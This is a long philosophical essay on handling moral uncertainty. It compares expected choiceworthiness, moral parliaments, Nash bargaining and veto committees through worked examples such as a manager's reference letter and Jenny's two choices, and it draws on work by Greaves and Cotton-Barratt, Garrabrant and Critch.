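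Colyvan, Cox and Steele tried to fit consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based theories into standard decision theory. They concluded that decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of all three, though not every version. They also concluded that a model which gets the verdicts right may still misrepresent why people act on them. This matters most for virtue-based theories, because virtue ethicists care about why people act.

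The manager's table scored letters on virtue, as though the virtue delegate ranked acts. But the manager might write the same truthful letter out of concern for her colleague or fear of a lawsuit. If the delegate ranks motives, each option has to be a letter together with a motive, and the manager can't pick a motive from a list. Negotiation also gives her another motive. If she writes the truthful letter because a die came up four, or because thirteen utilitarian delegates changed sides, she isn't acting from kindness. The delegate's score for the letter would then depend on how she came to choose it, but the bargaining model assumes the scores are fixed before bargaining starts.

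The delegate might instead rank whole lives. Decision theory allows outcomes of that size, and the delegate could score a letter by the kinds of life it is likely to lead to. But one letter seldom changes a life much, so the three scores would barely differ. On a fixed common scale, MEC would then give the virtue-based theory hardly any influence over the letter, or over most of the other small decisions that make up a life. Under Nash bargaining the theory would keep its full 15 per cent weight, because rescaling its utilities doesn't change the outcome.

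In practice, the manager could use only the version that ranks acts, but that version leaves out much of what separates virtue ethics from a list of duties that includes honesty and kindness.

### A delegate who won't trade

Kant distinguished between things that have a price, which something equivalent can replace, and things that have dignity, which are above all price. A Kantian delegate might say that duties belong in the second group and that offering to give one up for a concession elsewhere is itself wrong. The delegate would then object to any bargaining over duties, however good the terms. Bernard Williams's work on integrity suggests a similar objection, since he thought that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

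One answer is that a ban on lying applies to the manager, not to the imaginary delegates in her head. Delegates who swap votes tell no lies and break no promises, so a theory that judges only her acts gives its delegate no reason to refuse to bargain. This seems right for such theories, but Kant also cared whether people act from duty, and a person who keeps a promise because her delegates traded votes for it is not acting from duty. If a theory judges how she decides as well as what she does, its delegate can't bargain and still represent it.

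Some duties also leave no room for compromise. In the Trolley case, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider an option in which George's legs are dangled over the track, so that he survives and the trolley stops after killing only one of the two strangers. Under a theory that forbids using George as a means, this isn't a compromise, because it violates his rights just as pushing him does. A procedure that rewards compromise is therefore not neutral between a utilitarian, who can accept half of what she wants, and the delegate for George's rights, who can't.

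MEC includes the delegate's score in the average whether or not he consents. If he objects to being averaged, his objection applies equally to every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

In the parliament, his refusal changes the result. The truthful letter won there when the deontologists moved to it in return for 13 utilitarian votes. If the deontologists will vote only for the blunt letter, no other deal is possible, because the virtue delegates already back the truthful letter and any vote they gained for it would be a loss to the utilitarians. The false letter then wins with 60 votes, so the deontologists' refusal to bargain over honesty results in a lie.

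Nash bargaining has no standard way to handle him. If he stays and counts every agreement as no better than a breakdown, his gain is always zero, so every option's product is zero. If his refusal counts as a breakdown, the outcome is the fallback, a random dictator, which gives the false letter a 60 per cent chance. If the others bargain without him, with the worst scores as the fallback, the product is proportional to (4 + 6x)^0.60 × (1 − x)^0.15, where x is the chance of the false letter. This is largest at x = 2/3, compared with 1/3 when he took part in the bargaining.

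The moral marketplace suits him better as long as there is money to divide, because he can spend his quarter without anyone's agreement. The decision whether to lie in a letter can't be divided, so he gets a lottery ticket with a 25 per cent chance of winning, and he may well think it wrong to settle that question by lottery.

A member of the committee with vetoes only ever has to refuse, so the deontologist fits in without any adjustment. But he can't use his veto to remove a lie that is already there. Before the manager opened the drawer that held her deputy's draft, all three delegates were ready to settle on the talk. To agree to it, the deontologist has to trade a good chance of the fully honest letter for safety from the false one, which he won't do. If the manager then finds the false letter, the utilitarian delegate will veto any replacement.

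## Whether a bargaining agent acts as if it had one goal

Suppose all the manager's delegates have utility functions and are willing to bargain. A colleague who watches her write references for years, but never hears the delegates, might conclude that she has a single goal or that no single goal fits her behavior. The answer depends on the rule the delegates use and on how strictly we define "having a single goal."

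### Three senses of having one goal

In the weakest sense, a person has a goal if she maximises something each time she chooses. Almost everyone meets this standard, because an observer can assign 1 to whatever option she picks and 0 to every other option. The standard is slightly stricter if she must maximise a weighted sum of the theories' scores with positive weights, because she can then never pick an option that every theory ranks below another available one.

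A stronger sense requires that a single ranking explain all her choices. If she picks A when B is available, she cannot pick B on another day when A is available, unless she ranks them equally. She also cannot pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, unless she ranks all three equally.

The strongest sense is that of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, in which her one ranking also covers gambles and orders them by expected utility.

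| Rule | Maximises something in each choice | One ranking across choices | Maximises expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC on a fixed common scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MEC with the scale reset for each set of options | Yes | No | No |
| Parliament that votes on each decision separately | Yes, the number of votes | No, majorities can form a circle | No |
| Nash bargaining with a fixed disagreement point | Yes | Yes | No |
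| Nash bargaining with a disagreement point that depends on the options | Yes | No | No |
| Committee with vetoes | Only in a sense that an observer works out afterwards | Only a partial ranking | No |

Neither the committee nor the Nash bargainer with a fixed disagreement point maximises expected utility, but they violate different axioms. The committee satisfies independence but leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked. The Nash bargainer can compare any two lotteries that leave no theory below its disagreement score, but she violates independence.

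### A sum of logarithms

Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a sum without changing which option comes first. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, the rule therefore selects the option a that maximises

p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a) − d₂) + … + pₙ log(uₙ(a) − dₙ).

If a is a gamble, uᵢ(a) is its expected score on theory i. Without the logarithms, this formula would match MEC's, apart from a constant. The logarithms make each further unit of a theory's gain add less to the total than the one before, so raising the gain from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising it from 5 to 10.

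As long as the disagreement point stays fixed, the sum gives every lottery one number, so the bargainer's preferences can't form a cycle. To that extent she has a single goal. But her goal concerns whole lotteries, and the values of a lottery's prizes don't determine the lottery's value.

With every theory's disagreement score at 0, the Nash product was 0 for the manager's false letter, about 5.28 for the truthful letter, and about 5.72 for the agreed die roll (the false letter on a one or a two, otherwise the truthful one). If the product worked like expected utility, the die roll would score about 3.52, which is a third of 0 plus two thirds of 5.28. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers averaged, so no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts.

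The manager violates independence. She prefers the truthful letter to the false one. Mixing a two-thirds chance of the truthful letter into both options leaves the first as the truthful letter for certain and turns the second into the die roll. By independence she should still prefer the first, but she prefers the die roll.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a violation of this kind to show that bargaining is not a version of MEC with an unusual exchange rate. They don't count the violation as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from MEC must break at least one of the axioms. Greaves had also written in her slides that she didn't find it obvious that this was an objection.

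The position of the logarithm matters as much as its presence. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and a fair coin is about to be tossed. Act A scores (2, 1) on the theories if the coin lands heads and (1, 2) if it lands tails. Act B scores (2, 1) either way. If the scales are comparable, MEC is indifferent, since both acts average 1.5. But A has an expected score of 1.5 on each theory, while B has 2 on one theory and 1 on the other. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the Nash products are 1.5 for A and about 1.41 for B. The bargainer therefore prefers A, because she is risk-neutral about the coin but risk-averse about which theory is true.

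She could treat the two kinds of risk alike by taking logarithms of each outcome before averaging over the coin. That rule would maximise expected utility, but it could select an option that all her theories rank lower. For example, a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is worth 5 on both theories, while a sure (4, 4) is worth 4. But each outcome of the toss has a geometric mean of √(9 × 1) = 3, and the sure option has √(4 × 4) = 4, so the rule selects the sure option. By Harsanyi's theorem, an expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent whenever all her theories are must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, so she cannot take logarithms either before or after averaging.

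### Rolling again

A manager who strictly prefers the die roll to either letter will want to roll again once the die lands. If it shows a one, she is supposed to write the false letter, which has a product of 0, but rolling again has a product of 5.72. If it shows a four, she is supposed to write the truthful letter, but its product of 5.28 is also lower than that of another roll. She could keep rolling indefinitely, paying a small fee each time, and never send a letter. To avoid this, she has to stick to the first result even though she now prefers another roll.

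Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that sticking to it is reasonable and rejects the independence axiom. The essay *unpacking geometric rationality* reconstructs his proposal. An agent starts with a probability distribution over utility functions. To evaluate a gamble, she takes the ordinary average of each function over the possible outcomes, then the geometric average of the results. If the utility functions belong to moral theories and the probabilities are her credences in those theories, this is the Nash product with the disagreement point at zero.

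Garrabrant defends the idea with a story about a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and his preference is the stronger, so they would choose Boston. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California that he badly wants, in which case they will go there. They have to decide in advance what to do if he doesn't get it. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these fit the story:

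| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.68 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

Boston is better than Atlanta when the two are compared directly. But if there is already an 80 per cent chance of California, Atlanta is the better choice for the remaining 20 per cent, because Bob does so well in California that the other cases should favour Alice. This switch violates the independence axiom, under which adding the same 80 per cent chance of California to both options should not change which is better.

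Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to move the couple to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. A couple who decided afresh would pay. Garrabrant's couple refuse because they are carrying out a plan that was fair when they made it, and they care about what could have happened as well as what did. The story assumes that Bob has no good way to compensate Alice. If he did, they might do better to move to Boston and have him compensate her.

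The couple's refusal seems reasonable, and more reasonable than the resolute academic's would have been in the dean's scheme, because Alice would have a real complaint if Bob went back on the plan. If Sepielli is right that one can be unfair only to people, the manager's theories have no such complaint. She can still stick to the roll, but only because she has decided to, since she owes it to no one.

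If the person doesn't commit herself in advance, every theory may end up worse off. Suppose the scores are the same as before, but she chooses after the coin has landed. On heads she chooses between (9, 1) and (4, 4), and on tails between (1, 9) and (4, 4). With equal credences and a fixed disagreement point at (0, 0), she chooses (4, 4) in either case, because the product of its scores is 16 and the product for the alternative is 9. Before the toss, each theory's expected score is therefore 4, but it would be 5 if she committed to refusing (4, 4) however the coin landed.

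The same fault appears in population ethics. Ex-ante prioritarianism adjusts each person's expected welfare so that gains to the worse off count for more, then adds up the results. Gustafsson (2021) argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that this view recommends sequences of choices that worsen everyone's expectations. The logarithmic sum has the same form, with theories in place of people and credences as weights. Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because of the same complaint. MEC on a fixed scale avoids this fault. With equal weights, it selects (9, 1) on heads and (1, 9) on tails, because each averages 5 and the alternative averages 4.

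### Exchange rates that come out of the bargain

The bargain does come with a set of weights. Write gᵢ for theory i's gain under the agreement. The slope of log g is 1/g, so a very small increase in that gain raises the logarithmic sum by pᵢ/gᵢ per unit. In other words, a theory's implicit weight is its credence divided by its gain. The manager's die roll gives her three theories expected gains of 6, 4.67 and 6.67, so the weights are:

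- Utilitarian: 0.60 / 6 = 0.100
- Deontological: 0.25 / 4.67 = 0.054
- Virtue-based: 0.15 / 6.67 = 0.0225

With these weights, the false and truthful letters each score 1.00 and the blunt letter scores 0.63. The die roll also scores 1.00. Any Nash agreement must do so if we measure scores from the disagreement point, because each theory's gain times its weight equals its credence, and the credences add up to 1. No available lottery can score higher. If one did, the delegates could raise the logarithmic sum by shifting slightly towards it, so their agreement would not yet be the best one.

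In MEC's terms, the manager acts as though each theory's gain from the agreement were one unit of value. This is an intertheoretic exchange rate, although she never had to compare value between theories. She can't use the rate to find the agreement, because she needs to know the agreement to calculate the rate.

The weights make the false letter, the truthful letter and the die roll equally good, so perhaps she maximises a single utility function, the weighted sum of the theories' scores, and uses the die only to break the tie. Changing the options tests this. Suppose the colleague has gone abroad and she can't talk to him, so she must choose between the false letter and the blunt one. Each theory's worst score is still 0. The delegates now agree on a 60 per cent chance of the false letter and a 40 per cent chance of the blunt one. The gains are 6, 4 and 1.6, and the implicit weights become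 0.100, 0.0625 and 0.094.

If she had kept the first set of weights, she would have written the false letter, which scores 1.00 against 0.63. If she had used the second set in the original problem, she would have written the truthful letter for certain, since it scores about 1.78 and the false one scores 1.00.

No other set of weights fits both agreements. To be willing to randomise in both cases, she must regard the false letter as exactly as good as both the truthful one and the blunt one. All three letters would then be equally good, and so would any lottery between them. But a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of the false letter and a 65 per cent chance of the blunt one is worse than the talk and truthful letter on every theory she believes in, so with positive weights it can't be equally good. An observer could still explain all her choices by supposing that she is indifferent between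 the letters, but her never choosing that lottery would then be a coincidence.

### When the fallback depends on the options

The disagreement point has stayed fixed so far. If it moves when the options change, the bargainer no longer has even a single ranking. Suppose she has equal credence in two theories and can choose X, which scores (6, 2), or Y, which scores (4, 3). The disagreement point gives each theory its worst score on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative scores higher on one theory without scoring lower on the other. Because her credences are equal, the exponents are too, so she can compare the options by multiplying the two theories' gains over the disagreement point.

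| Available options | Disagreement point | X's product | Y's product | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and (0, 4) | (0, 2) | 6 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Y |
| X, Y and (7, 0) | (4, 0) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 × 3 = 0 | X |

Allowing lotteries doesn't change either result. In each case she rejects the third option, but its presence determines whether she prefers X or Y. Adding (0, 4) lowers the first theory's fallback to 0 and leaves the second's at 2, so X gives the second theory no more than its fallback. Adding (7, 0) lowers the second theory's fallback to 0 and leaves the first's unchanged, so Y gives the first theory no more than its fallback.

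This reversal can't occur if the disagreement point is fixed at (0, 0). X and Y then both have a product of 12, whatever other options are available. A fair coin toss between them scores (5, 2.5), for a product of 12.5, so the delegates agree on the toss in both situations.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommended considering only options on the Pareto frontier, so that Abdullah's rat study would not affect his grants. This doesn't help here, because (0, 4) and (7, 0) are both on the frontier. The random dictator, a lottery over the theories' favourite options, doesn't solve the problem either, because a new option can become some theory's favourite and so change the lottery's value.

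A fallback that doesn't depend on the options, such as doing nothing, is safer within a single decision. But doing nothing about a reference and doing nothing about a drowning child have very different scores. For one ranking to cover both decisions, each theory would have to give the fallback the same score in both, and in every other decision the person might face. But a fallback is usually chosen to describe what happens if these particular talks fail, so its score tends to vary from one decision to another.

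### What an observer could find out

In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences* (1991), Peters and Wakker model an observer who sees only which list of scores the bargaining parties choose from each set of available lists. Each set includes all mixtures of its lists, the parties always choose exactly one list, and failure to agree always leaves everyone with 0. If the parties ever choose list x from a set that also contains list y, they reveal a group preference for x over y.

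Peters and Wakker prove that a fixed set of such pairwise preferences fits the choices if and only if the rule satisfies Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing an unchosen option does not change the choice. One direction is easy to see. Suppose the parties choose list x from one set and list y from another, and both sets contain x and y. The overlap of the sets then contains both lists, and Nash's condition requires the parties to choose x from it and also to choose y, so x and y must be the same list.

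Pairwise preferences can still form longer circles. For two parties, Peters and Wakker rule these out by adding Pareto optimality and continuity, meaning that small changes in the available options make only small changes in the agreement. The parties then choose as if they maximised one function of their scores. For three or more parties, these conditions are not enough, and we have to assume directly that there are no circles of any length.

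In one of Peters and Wakker's examples, three parties bargain, and each is sure of at least 1 in the cases that matter. If the first party can't get more than 1, the agreement favours the third. If the second party can't, it favours the first, and if the third party can't, it favours the second. Given a choice between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), where the second party is stuck at 1, the group therefore takes (2, 1, 1). By the same rule it takes (1, 1, 2) over (1, 2, 1), and (1, 2, 1) over (2, 1, 1), so its choices form a cycle. This rule changes abruptly between cases, but Peters and Wakker also construct a continuous rule that produces a cycle, by extending an example David Gale published in 1960.

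The manager has three theories, so she can't assume that every rule satisfying Nash's independence condition will give her a consistent ranking. Nash's own rule does, for any number of theories, because the product it maximizes is the function that the observer is looking for.

Peters and Wakker's results also imply that continuous bargaining rules other than Nash's can favour mixtures. Suppose two options are each better on a different theory, and one of them gradually improves. A continuous rule selects the other option at first and the improved one at the end. Because it can't switch abruptly, at some point in between it must select a mixture of the two as the single best choice, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. MEC avoids this only by switching abruptly when the two options tie.

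Ok and Zhou (1999), in *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems*, extend the analysis to sets of options that need not contain mixtures. They show that no continuous rule on such sets can always avoid options that leave room for a Pareto improvement. If the manager refuses to use lotteries but always avoids such options, a small change in what is available will sometimes cause a large change in her decision.

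Observers can also learn something from choices that no single ranking fits. In experiments on consumer choice, people often can't decide between two options, such as flat A, which is near good schools, and flat B, which costs the same and is near work. If a third flat is added that is worse than B in both respects but still nearer to work than A, most people choose B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. If the third flat is instead even nearer to work than B but has worse schools, most people again choose B, which is now the intermediate option, and this is called the compromise effect.

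*Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) shows that both effects follow if the chooser consists of two selves who bargain. Each self ranks the options by one criterion and scores each option by how many of the available options it beats. The chooser takes the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest. With only two flats, each has a lower score of 0, so they tie. When the inferior flat is added, B beats two flats on distance and one on schools, so its lower score rises to 1, while A's stays at 0 because A still beats nothing on distance. When the extreme flat is added instead, B beats one flat on each criterion, so its lower score is again 1, and the other two flats have a lower score of 0.

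The procedure closely resembles Lloyd's Position Maximin, except that Lloyd first removes every option that is not Pareto optimal. According to de Clippel and Eliaz's analysis, removing those options eliminates the attraction effect but leaves the compromise effect. The person whose choice between X and Y depended on a third option also showed the compromise effect. Y was the intermediate option when (0, 4) was available, and X was the intermediate option when (7, 0) was available.

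De Clippel and Eliaz also work out conditions that an observer could check without knowing either self's ranking. For example, if a person chooses only one option from a pair, the observer infers that both selves prefer it. If the choices meet all the conditions, two bargaining selves can explain them, and the observer can largely recover the two rankings, though not which self has which. So a bargainer may be quite predictable without having one goal.

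The method depends on keeping the number of selves small. De Clippel and Eliaz cite work by Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen, who found that for many ways of combining selves, an observer who allows enough of them can explain any set of choices. The manager is in a better position than such an observer because she knows before she starts how many theories she takes seriously, and can't invent a new delegate each time her choices look odd.

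### Writing the procedure into the outcome

A defender of expected utility can say that the observer described the options badly. Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes the same apple when there are two. No ranking of "apple" and "no apple" fits his choices, but an ordinary ranking does once we distinguish taking an apple from taking the last one. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) examines this strategy in Sen's examples and in two paradoxes of choice under uncertainty, including the Allais paradox, in which people's choices violate independence.

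The same strategy works for the manager. Suppose an outcome includes both the letter and how she chose it. She can assign 5.72 to either letter if the agreed die roll selects it. If she chooses without rolling, she can assign 5.28 to the truthful letter and 0 to the false one. She then prefers the die roll without breaking any axiom, and she has no reason to roll again, because whichever letter comes up is worth 5.72. Garrabrant's couple can do the same by treating "Atlanta, after Bob's job fell through" as a different outcome from "Atlanta".

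The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is sympathetic to this approach and would rather keep the simple expected-utility rule and put constraints on the utility function. He notes that Richard Pettigrew has rewritten Lara Buchak's well-known rival to expected utility theory in this way. But he reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call it "utterly unpractical" to model regret like this, and concedes that they may be right.

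The axioms rule out less when the description of an outcome includes the rejected options. Suppose X and Y are both available in two situations, and a person chooses one of them each time. There are four possible patterns of choice, but a person with a single strict ranking must choose X both times or Y both times. If "Y when (0, 4) was available" counts as a different outcome from "Y when (7, 0) was available", and likewise for X, all four patterns are consistent with a single ranking, because the two situations no longer have any outcome in common. An observer who always allows such descriptions can call anyone an expected-utility maximiser, but can't use this to predict that person's next choice.

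The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is also hard to apply to the redescribed outcomes. Its axioms require the manager to rank every gamble over her outcomes, including one that yields "the false letter after a roll that gave it a one-in-three chance" for certain. Nobody could offer her that gamble, because the outcome couldn't both be certain and have had only a one-in-three chance.

One could allow a new distinction between outcomes only if the person has a reason to care about it. Sen's guest passes this test, because taking the last apple is rude. Garrabrant's couple probably pass it too, since Alice and Bob care about treating each other fairly. The manager's distinction is harder to justify, because her utilitarian theory gives her no reason to care whether a die produced the letter if the letter has the same effects. Her virtue-based theory might give her one, but then the difference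 belongs in that theory's scores before the delegates start to bargain. The 5.72 adds a preference for sharing influence among the theories, which none of the three theories contains. If she holds that value herself, she should give it a credence and its own delegate to bargain with the others.

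## How large a set of decisions is negotiated at once

The manager's delegates have so far bargained over a single letter. If they were also negotiating next month's training budget, they would have more to trade and might agree on a different letter. Bargaining theory doesn't specify how many decisions to include in one negotiation, and this is one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main reasons for preferring MEC.

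### Jenny's two choices

In one example, Jenny faces two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to efforts to prevent human extinction or to homeless people nearby. She divides her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours funding extinction prevention. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless people.

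| Combination | Utilitarian | Common-sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices one at a time, each negotiation covers two options on which the theories disagree, and the Nash bargain is a lottery weighted by her credences. She tosses one fair coin to decide about the killing and another to decide about the money. All four combinations are equally likely, so the expected score is 0 on each theory. One time in four, she kills someone and supports the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories.

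If the delegates instead negotiate over all four combinations, with each theory's worst score of −10 as the fallback, they agree to let two die and fund the extinction work. Each theory then scores 9, a gain of 19 over the fallback. They choose this combination because either theory's favourite would leave the other with no gain, and no lottery has a higher product of gains than 19 × 19.

So two fair bargains can add up to a plan that both delegates would reject. The decision about killing is worth only 1 to the utilitarian delegate and the decision about the money is worth 19, so he would give up the first to control the second. The common-sense delegate would make the opposite trade, but neither can offer it in separate talks. The example doesn't depend on equal credences. If Jenny's credence in utilitarianism is p, the two lotteries together are worth 10(2p − 1) to the utilitarian theory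 and the negative of that to the other. Whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.95, the joint bargain gives each theory 9, which is more than either gets from the lotteries.

MEC gives the same answer whether Jenny makes the two choices together or separately, provided she can treat the two columns as one scale. Killing gains 1 on one theory and loses 19 on the other, so she lets two die. The extinction work gains 19 and loses 1, so she funds it. Each theory's score for a combination of choices is the sum of its scores for the individual choices. The credence-weighted average is therefore also a sum, and she can maximise it by maximising each part. A product of gains can't be split up this way. MEC gives this result only if the theories treat the issues as separable. If the common-sense theory held that a killer must give her money to the poor of her own town, Jenny would have to consider the two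 choices together under MEC too.

She also needs to use the same scale for every choice. If she normalises each choice by its range, both theories' gaps count as 1, all the options tie, and MEC permits her to kill one person and support the homeless. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention in a note, crediting unpublished work by Lloyd, that normalised MEC also has a small-worlds problem. This weakens the case against bargaining, because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt chose a normalised version of MEC as their main standard of comparison. That version avoids the problem only if its scale comes from one fixed set of options for every decision.

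### Short sessions and a lifelong session

A small-world model treats decisions one or a few at a time, while a grand-world model treats many as one large choice. In the grandest model, an option is a complete plan for the rest of a person's life, covering everything that might happen to her. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this model as the fundamental one but quite impractical, so a usable theory has to work in small worlds. Since no way of dividing a life into small worlds is privileged, they want a theory to treat a wide variety of them consistently, which Nash bargaining does not do.

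The moral parliament can go wrong in the same way without any coins. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories and receives three requests, one after another. Granting each request scores −3 on a different theory and 1 on the other two, while refusing scores 0 on all three. Each request passes two to one, leaving every theory with a total of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so refusing all three would have been better on every theory. The delegates would notice this if they considered all the requests in a single session. Without a deal, the pretended lottery would be worth about −0.67 to each delegate, because whoever won it would grant the two requests that score 1 on his own theory. They would all prefer to refuse every request, which is worth 0.

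This leaves Newberry and Ord with a dilemma, because sessions wide enough to prevent such losses are too complicated to conduct. Thirty yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than a billion ways. With a fixed common scale and separable issues, someone using MEC would need only thirty comparisons. A parliament that met once for a person's whole life would at least avoid an arbitrary choice of how many decisions to include, but she would have to think through all her future decisions at once.

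Newberry and Ord fall back on common sense and would convene the parliament when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined. This is reasonable advice about when to use a parliament, but it doesn't help Jenny determine whether she has one decision or two, since each of her choices meets these conditions by itself.

Negotiating over several decisions at once is sometimes practical. Plant imagines a student with a credence of 0.4 in a theory that prioritizes reducing existential risk and 0.6 in one that prioritizes relieving poverty. She must choose between a career in AI safety research and one in international development, and also decide where to donate. Her time and money do five times as much good in AI safety according to the first theory, and twice as much good against poverty according to the second.

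Suppose her career and her donations are equally valuable, and a career split between two fields achieves only half as much. If she divides both in proportion to her credences, the result scores 3.9 on one theory and 2.4 on the other. If she works full time in development and gives 80 per cent of her donations to AI safety, the scores rise to 5.2 and 3.2. Her delegates can find this deal only if they discuss the career and the donations together.

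Plant rightly concludes that decision-making is complicated in practice, as planning a life is even for someone with no moral doubts. But when the issues are separable, a person with one utility function loses nothing by planning her life in pieces, whereas someone who bargains among moral theories may lose a great deal by doing so.

### Deciding as much as one can decide

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that there is a principled limit on how many decisions to negotiate at once. A theory of moral uncertainty is meant to help people decide what to do, so a person's options are the plans she is capable of deciding on at the time. They call this view decisionism and base it on work by Brian Hedden. Hardly anyone can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the delegates should not negotiate over a whole life at once. Jenny can easily decide on any of her four combinations,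 so her delegates should negotiate over all four, and she should let two die and fund the extinction work.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, because what Jenny is able to decide is a fact about her, and she can't get different advice by describing her situation differently. It is a weaker guide to how much the delegates should discuss, because people can decide on plans that they can't evaluate. Anyone can resolve to answer ten yes-or-no questions in a certain pattern, but few people could compare all 1,024 patterns on even one moral theory. The boundary would also depend on how well a person can plan, so two people with the same credences and choices ahead might get opposite advice because one can keep more in mind.

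Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also wanted the small-world verdicts to approximate the grand-world one, which decisionism doesn't guarantee. If Jenny hears about the money only after she has tossed a coin to decide about the killing, she is back to two separate bargains, each worth 0 to both theories. Under MEC on a fixed scale, she would lose nothing by hearing late. Decisionism therefore solves the example as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt wrote it, but the problem returns whenever decisions come up unexpectedly, as most do.

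### Keeping to the bargain

Suppose Jenny knows about both choices in advance but must make them a month apart. Her delegates agree that she will let two die now and fund the extinction work later. A month later, only the money remains to be decided, and the common-sense delegate would rather give it to the homeless. According to decisionism, her options are now just the two gifts, and bargaining afresh over them results in a coin toss.

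A utilitarian delegate who foresaw this would refuse the original deal. If he gave way on the killing and then had to toss for the money, he would expect −0.5, compared with 0 from two tosses. If the order of the choices were reversed, the common-sense delegate would have the same reason to refuse. Unless the first session can bind the second, the delegates end up with 0 each instead of 9. Jenny would not have this problem under MEC on a fixed scale, because each part of the plan is the best choice by itself when she comes to it.

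Plant suggests that delegates who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A delegate who insists on meat today will find the others unhelpful when he wants something later. This may work for dinners, but Jenny is unlikely to face another choice like the one about killing, and whoever gets his way first has little to fear from the others afterwards.

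The moral marketplace has a better method, because its delegates can own and sell things. If the common-sense delegate gives up his half of the $1 million in return for the decision about the killing, the utilitarian delegate owns all of it when the next session begins. Jenny then has to track and respect who owns what, which gives her the kind of hidden state that Wentworth found in markets.

It is harder to say what she should do if her credences change. Suppose that during the month Jenny reads an argument that lowers her credence in utilitarianism from 0.50 to 0.02. If she honours the contract, she gives away $1 million on behalf of a theory she is almost sure is false. If she reallocates the money by her new credences, the utilitarian delegate gave up the first choice for almost nothing. Under MEC she would ignore the earlier bargain. The extinction work is now ahead by 0.02 × 19 = 0.38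 on utilitarianism and behind by 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 on the other theory, so she would support the homeless, as she would at any credence in utilitarianism below 0.05.

### Delegates who predict differently

Delegates who foresaw such an argument could have provided for it in the contract, and a result from another field shows how. Harsanyi's theorem, which turned a person's utility function into a weighted sum of her theories' utility functions, assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that it fails for parties with different beliefs. Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers a machine that makes decisions for several people. If no other policy is to be better for all of them in their own estimation, the machine must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and over time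 it must give more weight to the people whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

For example, two people share a machine that can work on only one of their projects tomorrow. The first thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and the second thinks it is 20 per cent. A coin toss would give each an even chance of getting the machine. Both would prefer a contract that gives it to the first person if it rains and to the second if it stays dry, because each would then expect an 80 per cent chance of getting it.

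If their weights start out equal, they become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2 once it rains, a ratio of four to one. This is because each person's expected utility is a sum with one term for each kind of weather, multiplied by the probability that the person gives to that weather. Once the weather is known, only one term matters, and its probability multiplies the person's weight. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that works this way in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

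The contract is best only by the parties' own beliefs about the chance of rain, which can't both be right, so the gain from it is partly illusory. Exactly one of them will get the machine, just as with the coin, so an outsider who knew the true chance of rain might have no reason to prefer the contract.

Critch assumes that the parties have different beliefs about the facts. Moral delegates mostly don't, because they share one person's beliefs, so their weights stay fixed as in Harsanyi's theorem. An exception is a theory that includes factual claims, as a religious ethic might about what happens after death. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a research institute's announcement of Critch's result, mentions a further assumption that the parties have common knowledge of their situation, which delegates within one person easily meet.

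Delegates can also disagree about where moral argument will lead. In Gustafsson's example of the bold and safe options, an argument is about to raise a person's credence in one of two theories from 0.5 to 0.6. The argument will favour the first theory with a probability of 0.6 if that theory is true, but only 0.4 if the second is true. Delegates who are certain of their own theories will therefore make different predictions. If the argument does favour the first theory, Critch's rule turns equal weights into 0.5 × 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.4, a ratio of three to two. The person's new credences are in the same ratio because Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each theory by the probability of the evidence if that theory is true, and Critch's rule does the same to each delegate's weight.

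So the delegates can agree in advance that their weights will follow Jenny's credences. With equal starting weights and her two columns as the scales, they would agree to release the money to the homeless if an argument pushed her credence in utilitarianism below 0.05. The utilitarian delegate would accept this clause because he believes utilitarianism is true and so thinks such a strong argument against it is very unlikely to turn up. If one does, Jenny can change her mind without breaking the contract.

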